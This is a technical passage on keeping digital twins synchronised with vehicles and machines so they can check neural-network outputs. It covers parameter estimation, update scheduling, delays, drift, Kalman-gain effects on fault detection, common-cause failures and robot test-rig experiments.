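Suppose a twin stores a van's mass as 2,000 kg. If drag is ignored, an engine force of 4,000 N should accelerate the van at 2.0 m/s², but it accelerates at 1.6 m/s². Either the van is carrying an extra 500 kg, or it is climbing a gradient of about 4%.

Varied driving can separate the two explanations, though a single reading cannot. If the engine pushes with 8,000 N, for example, the heavier van accelerates at 3.2 m/s² and the van on the hill at 3.6 m/s². The general condition, called identifiability, is that two different sets of parameters must not produce identical measurements over the whole period (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025, *Fast Online Digital Twinning on FPGA for Mission Critical Applications*). A van that always pulls away with the same force on the same hill does not meet this condition.

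Joint estimation adds the mass to the quantities the filter tracks. The prediction step leaves the mass estimate unchanged apart from a small allowance for change, and the correction step adjusts it along with the speed. A larger allowance lets the estimate change faster. The allowance should be very small while the van is driving, because cargo isn't loaded on the move. An engineer could raise it whenever the doors open.

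The twin should adjust its parameters more slowly than its state, because most parameters change slowly and each reading carries little information about them. If the accelerometer's error has a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s², one reading at 4,000 N gives the mass to within about 310 kg. Averaging a hundred independent readings reduces that to about 31 kg. A twin that adjusted its mass fully after every reading would also raise its estimate of the van's mass on each hill and lower it on the way down. It would match the acceleration, but its mass estimate would be useless for predicting anything else, such as the stopping distance.

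All of this assumes that the equations are right and only the numbers in them are wrong. A widely used method from Kennedy and O'Hagan, called Bayesian calibration, drops that assumption. Ward, Choudhary and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous calibration of a digital twin*, applied it to a farm that grows salad in disused tunnels 33 m under London. Their model predicts temperature and humidity so that it can warn the growers of bad conditions ahead. The method describes each measurement *y* as a sum:

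*y*(*x*) = *η*(*x*, *θ*) + *δ*(*x*) + *ε* + *ε*ₙ

*x* stands for known conditions such as the time and the sensor's position, and *η* is the model's output with parameters *θ*. *δ* is the model's own error, *ε* is the measurement error, and *ε*ₙ is the numerical error of the computation. Calibration starts from a range of plausible values for *θ* and narrows it to those that fit the data.

The *δ* term matters because the farm model treats the tunnel as a single zone with one temperature. If air near the lamps is warmer than that, a calibration without *δ* has to compensate by changing a parameter, such as the ventilation rate. The model might then fit the data well, but the wrong ventilation rate would make its predictions inaccurate for a day when the growers changed the fans. However, *δ* can also absorb a real change in a parameter. Measurements alone often can't show how much of the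 mismatch to assign to *δ* and how much to the parameters, so the result depends on what the engineer knew about the parameters beforehand.

Bayesian calibration has two drawbacks for a running twin. Its computing time grows with the square of the number of data points, according to Ward and colleagues, and it assumes that the parameters stay constant over the data. The researchers addressed these problems with a sliding window that drops the oldest point and adds the newest, treating the parameters as constant only within each window. Each calibration can then start from the previous result. However, successive windows share most of their data, so reusing the result counts the same readings repeatedly and can make the parameters look more certain than they are.

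They compared this approach with a particle filter in which each particle was a set of possible parameter values. They tested the two methods first on artificial data with known parameters, then on measurements from the farm. The particle filter was faster and no less accurate.

A simpler method is enough for many machines. Mertens and Denil propose logging the machine's control signals and measurements, replaying the control signals through the twin, and comparing its output with the measurements. Each run serves as one test if the machine repeats a routine, while a machine that runs continuously might be tested on the last five minutes of data. If the twin no longer matches, the software searches for the parameters that minimise the sum of squared differences between the twin's output and the logged measurements. They tried this on a small gantry crane, which a later section describes.

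If refitting finds no parameter values that restore the match, the machine has probably changed in a way that the equations do not cover, and an engineer has to find a new model. For example, refitting can account for new tyres on a van but not for an added trailer, which requires different equations.

### Deciding when to send data

A twin aboard a car can usually take every reading its sensors produce. A twin on a remote server has to share a radio link, and in a factory it may have to combine data from robots, cameras and network equipment in different formats. *Digital Twin Synchronization* (Freitas, de Oliveira Filho and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common layer for industrial plants that collects and converts the data, with a separate "update supervisor" that decides when an update is needed.

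The simplest schedule is periodic, such as one message every tenth of a second. This wastes capacity when nothing changes, but it makes a missing message obvious. Under an event-triggered schedule, the sensor sends a reading only when it differs from the last one sent by more than a threshold. Because silence could mean either that little has changed or that the link is broken, the sensor also needs to send an occasional heartbeat message.

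An event trigger can also fire too often. Without a guaranteed minimum time between messages, it could generate them faster than any network could carry them. In *Distributed Observers with Dynamic Event-Triggered Communication*, Liu, Li and Li (2026) treat this minimum as essential to a practical design, and prove that their design has one when the system is linear and its equations do not change over time.

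Prediction-based schedules send even fewer readings. The sensor runs the same prediction as the twin and sends a reading only when the prediction is wrong by more than the threshold. With the cars closing at 10 m/s and a threshold of 0.5 m, a plain event trigger sends every reading, because the gap changes by 1 m between readings. A prediction-based trigger sends nothing while the closing speed is steady. If the car ahead then brakes at 3 m/s², the prediction is off by 0.5 m after about 0.6 seconds, and the sensor sends an update.

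Until then, the twin is wrong by up to 0.5 m, with no warning. This is as large as the combined standard deviation of the check in the earlier example, so the alarm threshold would have to allow for it.

*A Digital Twin Synchronization Protocol for Bandwidth-Limited IoT Applications* (Kalasapura, 2023) gives a way to choose such thresholds. The operator sets the acceptable error in the twin's output, and the software calculates a threshold for each input from how strongly the output depends on it. Suppose a twin predicts the gap one second ahead and may be wrong by up to 0.3 m. An error of 0.1 m in the current gap contributes 0.1 m, and an error of 0.2 m/s in the closing speed contributes 0.2 m, so thresholds of 0.1 m and 0.2 m/s together allow the full 0.3 m. The software can choose a different split if one reading takes more bandwidth to send.

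Kalasapura tested this system, called TwinSync, on artificial data with a link too small to carry every reading. Sending less made the twin more accurate. In the linear tests, the average error was 1.5 with TwinSync and 11.3 when every reading was sent, because the excess readings queued up and arrived late. When Kalasapura enlarged the link, sending everything gave the smaller error.

The same study used recordings that six roadside sensor nodes made as three cars drove past. The twin had to reproduce the estimated probability that a vehicle was present. TwinSync had a slightly higher average error than simpler schedules, but it kept that error within the limit of 0.2 and used much less capacity.

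Savings can be smaller when the data are harder to predict. In *Predict First, Sync When Needed*, Wanigarathna, Tarkoma and Morabito built a twin of a smartphone's radio connection that tracks ten quantities. A neural network predicted two of them, signal power and download speed, and the phone sent the other eight as usual, so the data could fall by at most 20%. In 47-minute trials that replayed recorded data over a live mobile network, traffic fell by 5.4% to 7.0%, partly because message headers take up space whatever the message contains.

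The twin in that study switches back to full updates when the distribution of its predictions moves too far from a reference. On 4G recordings made in a car, switching cut the average error in signal power from 1.71 to 0.16 decibels compared with prediction alone. The method saved only about 2% of the data, so the twin must have received full updates most of the time.

On 5G recordings from a car, the scheme avoided sending 19% of the data, nearly the maximum, but its predictions accounted for less than half of the variation in download speed. The switch apparently seldom triggered despite the poor predictions. While the true values are withheld, the switch checks only the predictions, so it can miss ones that look normal but are wrong. A twin that checks a learned model carries the same risk, which is a good reason to send some readings on a fixed schedule even when the predictions seem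 fine.

A twin can also request the data it needs. In *A Query-Driven Communication-Efficient Digital Twins Design for Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated a server that combines the views of several cars to plan their paths. Its twin estimates which obstacles matter most to each path and how outdated its information about them is, then queries the cars that can see them. On recorded and simulated driving datasets, the error in the planned paths was 24% lower than when every car sent compressed data about everything, and 18% lower than when cars sent whatever had gone longest without an update.

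In a test of the full design, answers arrived in time for 68% of the obstacles, and the average path error was 1.46 m. That accuracy may be useful for planning, but the path error is several times larger than the errors a distance check would need to catch.

### Delay, clocks and lost messages

A car travelling at 20 m/s towards a parked lorry covers 2 m in 100 milliseconds. If a distance reading takes that long to reach the twin, and the twin treats it as current, the reading overstates the gap by 2 m. With the combined standard deviation of 0.5 m used earlier, this gives a residual of four standard deviations, which is enough to raise an alarm even though only the timing is wrong.

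The usual remedy for delayed readings is to time-stamp each one. *Digital Twin-assisted belief-state reinforcement learning for latency-robust ISAC in 6G networks* (2026) describes a twin that stores time-stamped readings in a buffer, takes the newest one available, and uses an extended Kalman filter to estimate the current state from it. The filter's model assumes constant velocity, so it updates each position by adding the velocity times the elapsed time. If a lorry approaching at 20 m/s was 30 m away 100 milliseconds ago, the model places it 28 m away now.

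Very little error remains after this step. If the car was braking at 8 m/s², assuming constant velocity introduces an error of only 4 cm over 100 milliseconds, and an error of 0.5 m/s in the speed adds 5 cm. A delay is therefore a minor problem if its length is known. An unknown delay is more serious because a clock that is wrong by 50 milliseconds makes the lorry's distance wrong by 1 m, which prediction cannot correct.

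Clocks can be off by much more than that. Kalasapura's roadside nodes had no internet connection in the field to set their clocks automatically, so the researchers set them by hand at the start. They still found offsets of several seconds between the nodes, the server and the GPS records. They had considered a GPS receiver for every node, but it interfered with the microphone data. They aligned the recordings afterwards by finding the time shift at which the sensor signals best matched the distance to the passing car. This is fine for an experiment, but a check in a moving car needs accurate clocks from the start.

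Readings may also arrive out of order. If one from 300 milliseconds ago arrives after newer ones, the software can discard it. Alternatively, it can go back to the state it saved for that moment, apply the correction, and repeat the later steps. Discarding is simpler and loses little information if readings are frequent. Going back is worthwhile when the late reading comes from the only sensor that measures some quantity.

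When a message never arrives, the filter predicts without correcting. In the gap example, each prediction adds 0.018 m² to the variance, so after one second without radar the standard deviation has grown from 0.27 to 0.50 m. The gain for the next reading rises from 0.2 to 0.41, so the twin catches up quickly once readings resume. During the gap, the check has to allow larger differences, and at a threshold of three standard deviations its alarm limit widens from 1.5 to 1.9 m.

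That calculation assumes that the errors in successive predictions are independent. If the closing speed was wrong by 1 m/s from the start, the gap is wrong by a metre after a second. Yang and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error that grows by a fixed amount with each missed update of an obstacle. The fixed amount covers cases in which the twin simulates the wrong behaviour, such as a car going straight on when it is turning. The bound assumes that the simulation never magnifies existing errors.

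A twin used as a check needs a limit on how long it may extrapolate without fresh data. *Thermodynamic Digital Twins* (2026) includes a similar rule for swarms of moving machines, though it reports only numerical tests. Once the time limit has passed, the software should report that it has no valid reference. If it kept widening its alarm threshold instead, it would eventually accept any output.

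Faster communication also helps, but the reported gains are modest. In numerical tests for mobile networks, *Delay-Aware Digital Twin Synchronization in Mobile Edge Networks With Semantic Communications* (2025) reduced the synchronisation delay by up to 13.2%. That would reduce the car's 2 m error from a 100-millisecond delay by about 26 cm, whereas an accurate time stamp removes nearly all of it.

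### Computing the update in time

Computation also adds delay. Predicting and correcting a few quantities takes very little work, but refitting a model takes much more. On a laptop with an Apple M2 processor, the smartphone twin of Wanigarathna and colleagues took 26 milliseconds per cycle without retraining and 769 milliseconds with it. A car moving at 20 m/s travels about half a metre in 26 milliseconds and about 15 m in 769 milliseconds. A sensible design would refit the model in the background and use the old parameters until the refit finishes, which is safe as long as the parameters change slowly.

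Xu and colleagues tried to speed up the refit. Their software recovers a system's equations from its measurements, and they timed it on a model of the F-8 Crusader, a jet fighter. A small graphics processor of the kind used in robots took 0.323 seconds for the smallest version of the model and 1.54 seconds for the largest. An FPGA, a chip whose circuits an engineer can rearrange for one task, took 0.041 and 1.04 seconds, respectively.

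The FPGA times come from a simulation of the chip, and the design may not fit on it. The design software estimates that even the smallest version needs about 314,000 basic logic elements, but the board has 252,000. The researchers suspect that this estimate is too high and recommend testing on a real board. Neither study tested its computer in a vehicle, where heat and competing software could slow it down.

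### Measuring the match while the machine runs

Engineers need a number that shows whether synchronisation is working. Mertens and Denil take several such measures from the methods engineers use to validate models before a machine is built. Suppose a twin predicts that a car's speed will fall from 4 to 3, 2 and then 1 m/s, each with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, and the measured speeds are 4.1, 3.1, 2.1 and 1.5 m/s. The table shows the result of each measure for this example.

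| Measure | Calculation | Result | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error | Square the differences, average them, take the square root | 0.26 m/s | A single limit may be too loose at low speed and too tight at high speed |
| Distance scaled by uncertainty | Divide each difference by the prediction's standard deviation, then proceed as above | 1.3 | Grows very large if the standard deviation is near zero, and hides errors if it is too big |
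| Average relative error | Divide each difference by the prediction, then average | 15% | Grows very large if a prediction is near zero |
| Maximum relative error | Take the largest of those ratios | 50% | Same, and one bad reading decides the result |

The last reading causes most of the error in every row, but only the maximum makes this obvious. Mertens and Denil suggest feeding errors of increasing size into a simulation to see how much each measure changes, because this is hard to tell from the formula alone.

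Other measures align two series in time before comparing them. Dynamic time warping, for example, can match a reading to an earlier or later prediction if the shapes agree. It suits a production line, where the number of finished parts matters more than exactly when each one appears. Mertens and Denil avoid it for machines that follow equations of motion, because the twin has to get the timing right too. If a twin predicted every braking manoeuvre 100 milliseconds late, the alignment would remove nearly all of the error, even though a vehicle at 20 m/s travels a significant 2 m in that time.

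Whichever measure engineers choose, they should apply it to the prediction from before the correction, because the correction pulls the twin toward the sensor reading even if its equations are poor. In the Kalman example, the radar reading differed from the prediction by 0.5 m, and a correction with a gain of 0.8 would have reduced the difference to 0.1 m. For a twin that only copied its sensors, the difference after correction would be zero.

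A good score also applies only to the conditions in which the machine has been running. A twin's validity domain is the range of conditions in which it has been shown to be accurate enough for its purpose. Before delivery, engineers can explore that range with planned experiments. Mertens and Denil point out that a machine in service has work to do, so engineers can compare its twin only with data from normal operation. They cannot have the machine repeat a manoeuvre for a test, and planned downtime usually goes to maintenance.

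In ordinary driving, a van takes mostly gentle bends, where the sideways force on a tyre rises almost in proportion to its slip angle. Months of such data can fix that ratio very precisely but contain almost no information about where the tyre stops gripping. The twin could match the van on every delivery round for a year and still be badly wrong in an emergency swerve, when a learned model is also likely to be furthest from its training data. Track tests can supply some of the missing data, but their results become outdated as the tyres wear. The software can also record which speeds, loads and cornering forces the comparisons between twin and van have covered, and flag any prediction outside those ranges as untested.

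## How the check fails when the twin drifts or shares the model's errors

Suppose a van's twin calculates road speed by multiplying the wheels' rotation rate by a stored tyre radius of 0.340 m. After a year, wear has reduced the radius to 0.334 m, but nobody has updated the twin. At a true speed of 30.0 m/s, the twin calculates about 30.5 m/s. A check compares the twin's speed with a neural network's estimate from camera images and raises an alarm if the two differ by more than 0.6 m/s.

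When the true speed is 30.0 m/s and the twin estimates 30.5 m/s, a little noise is enough to cause a false alarm even if the network's output is correct. If the network wrongly outputs 31.0 m/s, it differs from the twin by only about 0.5 m/s, and the check misses the error. If the software replaces rejected outputs with the twin's value, a false alarm also gives the controller 30.5 m/s instead of the correct 30.0 m/s.

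The worn tyres are an example of drift, a growing mismatch between a twin and its physical system. The table lists the main reasons a twin becomes a bad reference.

| Cause | What the operator sees | Likely effect on the check |
|---|---|---|
| Wear | Residuals that lean further to one side each month | False alarms in one direction, missed errors in the other |
| Unrecorded maintenance | A sudden jump after a service | False alarms and wrong fallbacks |
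| Operation outside the validity domain | Large residuals in rare manoeuvres and small ones otherwise | A false alarm or missed error in an emergency |
| Stale data | A prediction that stops following the machine | False alarms, or missed errors if the network uses the same data |
| Sensor fault | A jump that may fade within seconds | Missed errors once it has faded |
| Tampered data | Possibly nothing | Missed errors |
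| A learned twin with the network's training data | Small residuals, even when both are wrong | Missed errors |

### Where the errors come from

Maintenance can make a twin wrong even when it improves the machine. If the van's twin had gradually learned the radius of the worn tyres and a garage then fitted new ones, the twin would calculate 29.5 m/s on the drive home when the true speed was 30.0 m/s. Abbasi, Pruski and Sottet point out in *Semantic drift evaluation in language and data-specific digital twin frameworks* that maintenance may also alter a sensor's unit of measurement or the structure of its data. A change from bar to psi would be obvious because the numbers would be about 14 times larger. It would be easier to overlook a new pressure sensor that measures relative to the surrounding air instead of a vacuum, which would lower the readings by about 1 bar.

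A twin can be wrong even when the machine hasn't changed, if it is used outside the conditions for which it is valid. If a van's twin still predicts grip when the tyres slide in an emergency swerve, the check may reject a neural network's correct detection of the slide.

Stale data can get past the time limit recommended in the previous section. A faulty gateway might repeat the last message with a new time stamp, so a tank's level stays at 2.00 m in the records while the tank drains. If the learned model and the twin both use that reading, their outputs can match at 2.00 m until the tank is empty. Software can flag values that repeat exactly, because real readings usually vary a little. False data that look like normal operation are harder to detect. A later section describes a robot whose wheel data showed motion while the robot stood still.

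Fett, Turner and colleagues (2023) observe in *Extension of the system boundary of the Digital Twin onto the sensors* that twins usually take sensor data as given. Such a twin models the machine but not its sensors, so it can represent a faulty reading only as a change in the machine.

Tampered data can be harder to detect than a fault, because an attacker can choose false values that agree with one another. The National Academies call it essential to detect such attacks on sensors. Comparing the network with the twin offers little protection if both use the altered data. Engineers need other defences, such as authenticated messages and a sensor on a separate connection.

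A twin can also be a learned model, since engineers often replace a slow simulation with a fast neural network. Suppose the twin of the van in the first section were a network trained on the same compact-car recordings as the sideways-speed network. When the van's true sideways speed reached 2 m/s, both networks would probably level off near 1 m/s, and the residual would be close to zero. Retraining on the van's own data would help, but Chen and colleagues warn of unstable updates and catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned about earlier conditions. The National Academies add that many learning methods minimise average error, so the trained models may still make large errors on rare events.

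### How synchronisation can hide a fault

A high gain *K* (the share of each disagreement that goes into the correction) limits the error from an inaccurate model, but it also makes the twin follow an inaccurate sensor.

Consider a twin that predicts the level in a storage tank once a minute. The tank has a small leak that the twin does not model, so every prediction would be 0.01 m too high even if the previous estimate were exact. Call this model error *w*. If a prediction is wrong by *e*, the correction reduces the error to (1 − *K*)*e*, and the leak adds *w* before the next reading:

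*e*ₖ₊₁ = (1 − *K*)*e*ₖ + *w*

The error settles when it no longer changes from one step to the next. Setting *e*ₖ₊₁ equal to *e*ₖ gives a standing error of

*e* = *w*/*K*

In *Analysis increments for model bias diagnosis and correction*, Bach (2026) derives the general result for Kalman filters with a constant gain, including systems with many variables. The paper is about weather and climate prediction, where models with small constant errors run for years.

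Now suppose the tank has no leak, but its level sensor suddenly starts to read too high by a constant amount *b*. The first bad reading differs from the prediction by *b*. The twin then moves its estimate by *Kb* towards the sensor, so the next difference is (1 − *K*)*b*. After *k* steps, the residual is

*r*ₖ = (1 − *K*)ᵏ*b*

The table compares two gains.

| Gain *K* | Standing error if *w* = 0.01 m | Share of the sensor bias still visible after ten steps |
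|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 m | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.2 m | 60% |

With the higher gain, a sensor bias of 0.1 m produces a residual of 0.1 m at first and about 0.1 mm ten minutes later. The residual shrinks because synchronisation pulls the twin's level towards the biased reading, until the twin is wrong by almost the full 0.1 m. An operator who sees the small residual might conclude that the problem had gone away.

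Bach shows that a constant sensor bias acts like an extra model error, and that the average correction cannot separate the two. In the tank example, the sensor bias eventually disappears from the residual, but in some other systems part of it remains. For example, if a tank of hot water loses a tenth of its excess temperature every minute, a twin that models this cooling will keep predicting a lower temperature than a thermometer that reads high. At a gain of 0.5, about 18% of the bias remains in the residual indefinitely, and at 0.05 about 69% does.

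In simulations for *On the optimality of Kalman Filter for Fault Detection*, Zhou and Zhu (2023) compared a Kalman filter with a copy of the same model that received no corrections. They set both tests to give false alarms on about 1% of normal readings. After a sudden constant fault, a test of the filter's latest residual raised an alarm on 1.4% of readings, while a test of the uncorrected model did so on 79.6%. For a fault that grew gradually, the rates were 1.5% and 61.5%. The filter's residual peaked when the sudden fault began and then shrank, so an operator who missed the first alarm would have seen little sign of the fault afterwards.

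Summing the filter's residuals over about 2,000 readings raised its detection rate for the sudden fault to 75%, but made the check depend on a long history of readings. When the error oscillated, the uncorrected model raised alarms on only 1.0% of readings, the same as its false-alarm rate, while the filter with summed residuals reached 85%. These simulations assumed a perfect model, which favours the uncorrected version because nothing makes it drift from the true values.

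The choice of gain matters less if a broken sensor becomes erratic. *Physics-informed machine learning for sensor fault detection with flight test data* (2020) describes an aircraft sensor that failed during a recorded flight. A simple Kalman filter's estimates often differed from the readings of both the failed sensor and a working duplicate, but the spread of its residuals grew significantly only after the failure. Gains from 0.001 to 0.1 gave similar results. Each erratic reading creates a new discrepancy, so the twin has no constant bias to absorb.

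No single gain suits all conditions. The National Academies describe the same dilemma for models that learn continuously, which should adapt slowly when only noise is changing and quickly when the machine changes sharply. The Academies regard setting that rate automatically as an unsolved research problem.

### Why the monitored output must stay out of the update

The same arithmetic applies if the twin uses the network's output as one of its measurements. For example, a twin with a gain of 0.5 might correct itself using the output of the network that estimates the gap to the car ahead, instead of using radar. If the network suddenly starts to overestimate the gap by 2 m, the residual is 2 m at the first reading, then 1 m, then 0.5 m. With an alarm limit of 1.5 m, the check flags only the first wrong output.

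A gradual error may never trigger an alarm. If the network's error grows by 0.1 m with every reading and the gain is 0.5, the residual levels off at 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 m. At ten readings a second, the network's error reaches 10 m after ten seconds, and the check still accepts its output. With a gain of 0.05, the residual would approach 2 m, enough to trigger an alarm, but only after the network's error had reached several metres.

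The twin therefore must not use the output it monitors to update itself. Engineers must also trace indirect routes. If the software estimates the van's mass from a speed that the network supplied, for example, the network's error enters the twin through the mass. The twin may use the network's output to simulate what would happen next, as it does when it checks a steering command, as long as it does not use the result to correct its record of the real machine.

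### When one cause affects both

Removing the direct connection does not make the two sources independent. Suppose the network makes one error in every 1,000 outputs and the twin's check misses 1% of them. If the misses are unrelated to the cause of the error, the rate of undetected errors is

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000 outputs. Now suppose that a tenth of the network's errors have a cause that also makes the twin wrong in the same way, so that the check misses all of them. The check still misses 1% of the others, and the rate becomes

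0.001 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.000109

This is about 11 in 100,000, 11 times the earlier figure. At ten outputs a second, that is about four undetected errors an hour instead of one every three hours.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and a more accurate twin would barely reduce it. If the check missed only 0.1% of the unrelated errors, the rate of undetected errors would fall from 10.9 to 10.1 in 100,000. Halving the share of errors with a common cause would instead reduce it to about 6 in 100,000. Beyond a certain point, money is better spent making the twin different from the network than making it more accurate.

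The twin and the network can make the same error because they share a camera, a clock, a power supply, a map or a set of training recordings. They can also share an assumption. If the engineers who chose the network's training data and those who wrote the twin's equations both assumed that vans never carry more than a tonne, both systems can be wrong about an overloaded van.

Measuring how often the twin misses a network's errors takes a lot of data. If the network made 50 errors in a trial and the twin caught them all, the twin could still miss up to about 6% of errors, at the 95% confidence level. A network that errs once in 1,000 outputs would need to produce about 50,000 outputs to make 50 errors, and someone would need to know the true value for each output. Errors that occur in runs provide less information than the same number of independent errors.

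### What a large residual can mean

Even when the check raises an alarm, the size of the residual is not enough to identify the cause. The network, the twin, or a sensor that supplies the twin may be wrong, or the machine may have changed.

In the first section's example, the car's speed of 5 m/s and steering reading of 10 degrees imply a yaw rate of 19 degrees per second. If a network that estimates the yaw rate from camera images outputs 5 degrees per second, the network may be wrong, or the front tyres may be sliding. The steering sensor could also be reading too high, or hitting a kerb could have bent the steering linkage so that the wheels no longer point where the sensor indicates.

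A second simple law, which uses different sensors, can help show whether the network or the twin is wrong. In a turn, the outer rear wheel travels faster than the inner one, and the difference in speed equals the yaw rate multiplied by the distance between the wheels. If they are 1.5 m apart, their speeds should differ by 0.51 m/s at 19 degrees per second and by 0.13 m/s at 5 degrees per second. A measured difference of 0.51 m/s suggests that the network is wrong. A difference of 0.13 m/s supports the network and shows that the twin's prediction is wrong, but does not explain why.

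Further driving can narrow down the remaining explanations. If the tyres were sliding, the twin's predictions will be accurate again on the next dry, straight road. If the steering sensor reads about 7 degrees too high, the twin will predict a turn of 14 degrees per second while the car goes straight. A bent linkage can produce the same pattern, so a mechanic has to inspect the car to tell which fault it is.

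The wheel-speed law fails if a rear wheel spins or locks, and it adds nothing if the network already uses wheel speeds to calculate its answer. Using a third sensor or estimator to settle disagreements by majority can also fail, because two sources with a common fault will outvote the one that is right.

Chen and colleagues note that if the twin is at fault, data from normal operation may not show whether the cause is a wrong parameter, missing physics or a badly fitted learned component. The National Academies similarly note that an unusual reading may come from a broken sensor or from a rare event that the twin needs to represent. Software that discards every outlier leaves rare events out of the twin, but if it accepts them all, a broken sensor can corrupt the twin.

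Comparing residuals at several points in a machine gives more clues about the source of an error. In *Hidden Markov Inference Framework for Error Propagation Mitigation in Modular Digital Twins*, Najafi and Mirzaei simulated a chain that runs from an actuator through a mass on a spring to two position sensors. A noisy sensor mainly affects its own residual, whereas a change in the mass or the spring first affects the predicted motion and then everything after it. Slow drift shifts the average residual over a long period. Their software estimates which of these conditions is most likely at each moment. Each requires a different response, such as giving a noisy sensor less weight or refitting the model of the motion.

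The simulation gave the researchers two advantages that an operator would not have. They could compare each part of the twin with the exact output of the corresponding part of the simulated machine, including its true position. They also knew which fault they had introduced and when, and used this to match the software's categories to the actual conditions.

### Remedies and their limits

Giving the twin its own sensors reduces common-cause errors, because a fault in the network's camera does not affect a twin that uses radar. But separate sensors cost money and take up space, and bad weather or a failed clock can still affect both the camera and the radar. Fett and colleagues tried a cheaper approach on a test rig for rolling bearings. For each physical sensor, they trained a virtual sensor that calculates the same quantity from all the other sensors, then set the alarm limit at ten times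 the virtual sensor's average error. When they added an offset to stored vibration data, the software detected it.

That test covered a single fault, and some of the virtual sensors were very inaccurate. The one for axial force had an average error of 24% of the recorded range, so its alarm limit was more than twice that range. Each sensor also supplies data to the virtual versions of all the others, so one faulty sensor could trigger several alarms. The researchers acknowledge that their limits do not handle this properly.

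A frozen copy of the twin receives no corrections, so it preserves the evidence that synchronisation erases. In the tank example, a constant sensor bias would stay fully visible in the copy's residual. But the leak would make the copy wrong by 0.2 m after 20 minutes and by more than 14 m after a day, so engineers have to restart it regularly. If they restart it from a live twin that has already absorbed a bias, they copy the bias as well. Freezing only the parameters can be better. A copy of the van's twin that keeps the tyre radius from the last service can still follow the van's movements, and comparing its radius with the live twin's shows how much the live twin's radius has changed since the service.

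Statistics can help engineers decide which copy to trust. In *Alignment Monitoring*, Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025) developed a monitor that scores two models' predictions against what actually happens and puts error bounds on the difference between their scores. The bounds hold throughout the run with a probability the engineer chooses. In tests on standard computer models of random processes, the monitor could often identify the better model after a few hundred observations. It needs to observe the system's state directly, so a biased sensor would distort the scores. The researchers also point out that a model's good record is little guide to its future accuracy without some assumption about how the system may change.

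Drift alarms detect lasting changes rather than single large residuals. According to Chen and colleagues, alarms based on prediction error need little computation but may sound late, especially when the change is gradual. Alarms that compare the distribution of recent data with an older reference can sound before the error grows, though they may need a lot of data and computing time. They can also react to harmless changes. For example, a van on a new delivery route produces different data even if its twin is still accurate. An alarm should therefore prompt a test of the twin before anyone changes it. A later section covers trials of such detectors.

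Weather forecasters also track the average correction, which would be a useful signal for many twins. If a model is accurate, its corrections should average zero. In the tank example, the twin has to lower its estimate by an average of 0.01 m a minute to account for the leak, whether the gain is 0.5 or 0.05. The average correction therefore reveals the model error even when a high gain keeps the residual small. Bach proves that repeatedly subtracting the average correction from the model's predictions removes all the bias that the observations can reveal, provided the sensors are unbiased. A constant sensor bias in the tank would go undetected because the long-run average correction would still be zero.

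Engineers should also validate every update before using it in the check. Chen and colleagues describe a system that keeps one copy of the model in use while updating an idle copy. The idle copy replaces the live one only after passing a test on new data. This protects against a failed update, but passing the test does not guarantee accuracy under later conditions. If a biased sensor caused the update, the new copy may pass because it matches the biased readings better. A test against a sensor that had no part in the update would expose this.

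The last remedy is to stop using the twin when its recent predictions have been poor. Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues (2026), in *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN*, simulated this for a mobile network in which one program tries to lower a mast's transmit power and another tries to raise it. A twin predicts the result of each of 21 settings and picks the best. When the running average of the twin's prediction error reaches a threshold, the software returns to the setting that has worked best on the live network.

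The researchers made the twin inaccurate by modelling neighbouring masts as transmitting 10 dB above their real power. Always following the twin then scored 11.19 points below the best possible setting, on a scale that combines data throughput and power use. With the switch, the gap was 0.55 points. Throughput was about 64 Mbit/s with the switch and 53 Mbit/s without it.

They also give a formula for the delay before the switch acts. If the twin's error jumps from zero to a constant *m*, the number of steps is

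*n* = ln(1 − *τ*/*m*) / ln *β*

rounded up, where *τ* is the threshold and *β* is the weight that the running average gives to its previous value. With their settings of *τ* = 1 and *β* = 0.7, an error of 2 triggers the switch after two steps and an error of 1.1 after seven. A constant error below 1 never does.

The result may somewhat overstate how well the method works. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the lowest loss in the same runs they reported, and one simulator supplied both the twin and the "live" network. The method also assumes that the twin is accurate during the first ten steps and that the best setting changes slowly. The second assumption fails for steering, so the method can't be used there unchanged, because the best steering angle from a minute ago is useless on a different stretch of road. A car that stops using its twin needs a fallback that doesn't depend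 on past commands, such as slowing down and leaving a larger gap.

When a twin checks a learned model, the software also has to measure the twin's recent error against sensor readings, not the model's output. Otherwise, a model that kept giving wrong outputs would make the twin look inaccurate, and the software would stop using the twin and leave the faulty model unchecked.

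## Experiments on industrial test rigs and robots

Measuring a twin's error against sensor readings works only if the readings are accurate. Betzer, Boudjadar and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Twin Enabled Runtime Verification for Autonomous Mobile Robots under Uncertainty*, ran into this problem with a TurtleBot3 Burger, a small two-wheeled robot that maps its surroundings with a laser scanner (lidar). They calculated the robot's actual speed from its changing position on the map. A common mapping program, gmapping, uses wheel rotation as well as lidar, so it reported movement when the wheels were slipping and the robot was standing still. Hector SLAM, which uses only lidar, avoided this error, although lidar noise can still affect it.

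This is a small example of a common-cause failure. If the motors turn the wheels at a commanded 0.05 m/s, and the check calculates the actual speed from the rotation of the same wheels, the two speeds agree however badly the wheels slip.

### A wheeled robot on a bumpy mat

Betzer and colleagues wrote three rules for the robot's twin, which runs on a remote computer and exchanges messages with the robot. The robot must always be able to brake before it reaches an obstacle. Its actual speed must not fall too far below the commanded speed. A lidar reading that differs sharply from those on both sides counts as an error, because a real obstacle would show up at more than one angle. In the full design, the robot sends each command to the twin and carries it out only after the twin's software approves it.

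The researchers tested only the speed rule. The robot drove over a yoga mat with objects hidden under it, at commanded speeds from 0.015 to 0.1 m/s. When its actual speed fell too far below the commanded speed, the twin's software raised the command by half the difference, up to the robot's maximum of 0.22 m/s. For example, a stationary robot with a command of 0.06 m/s would receive a new command of 0.09 m/s.

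Without the twin, the robot got stuck on a bump after about 100 seconds and stayed there until the commanded speed reached 0.1 m/s at around 250 seconds. It later got stuck again and never got free. With the twin, it crossed the same bump after one correction and got past two later obstacles. The mean squared difference between commanded and actual speed fell by 41%, from 0.0017 to 0.0010. The root-mean-square error fell by only about 23%, from 0.041 to 0.032 m/s, and 0.032 m/s was still large for a robot with a top commanded speed of 0.1 m/s.

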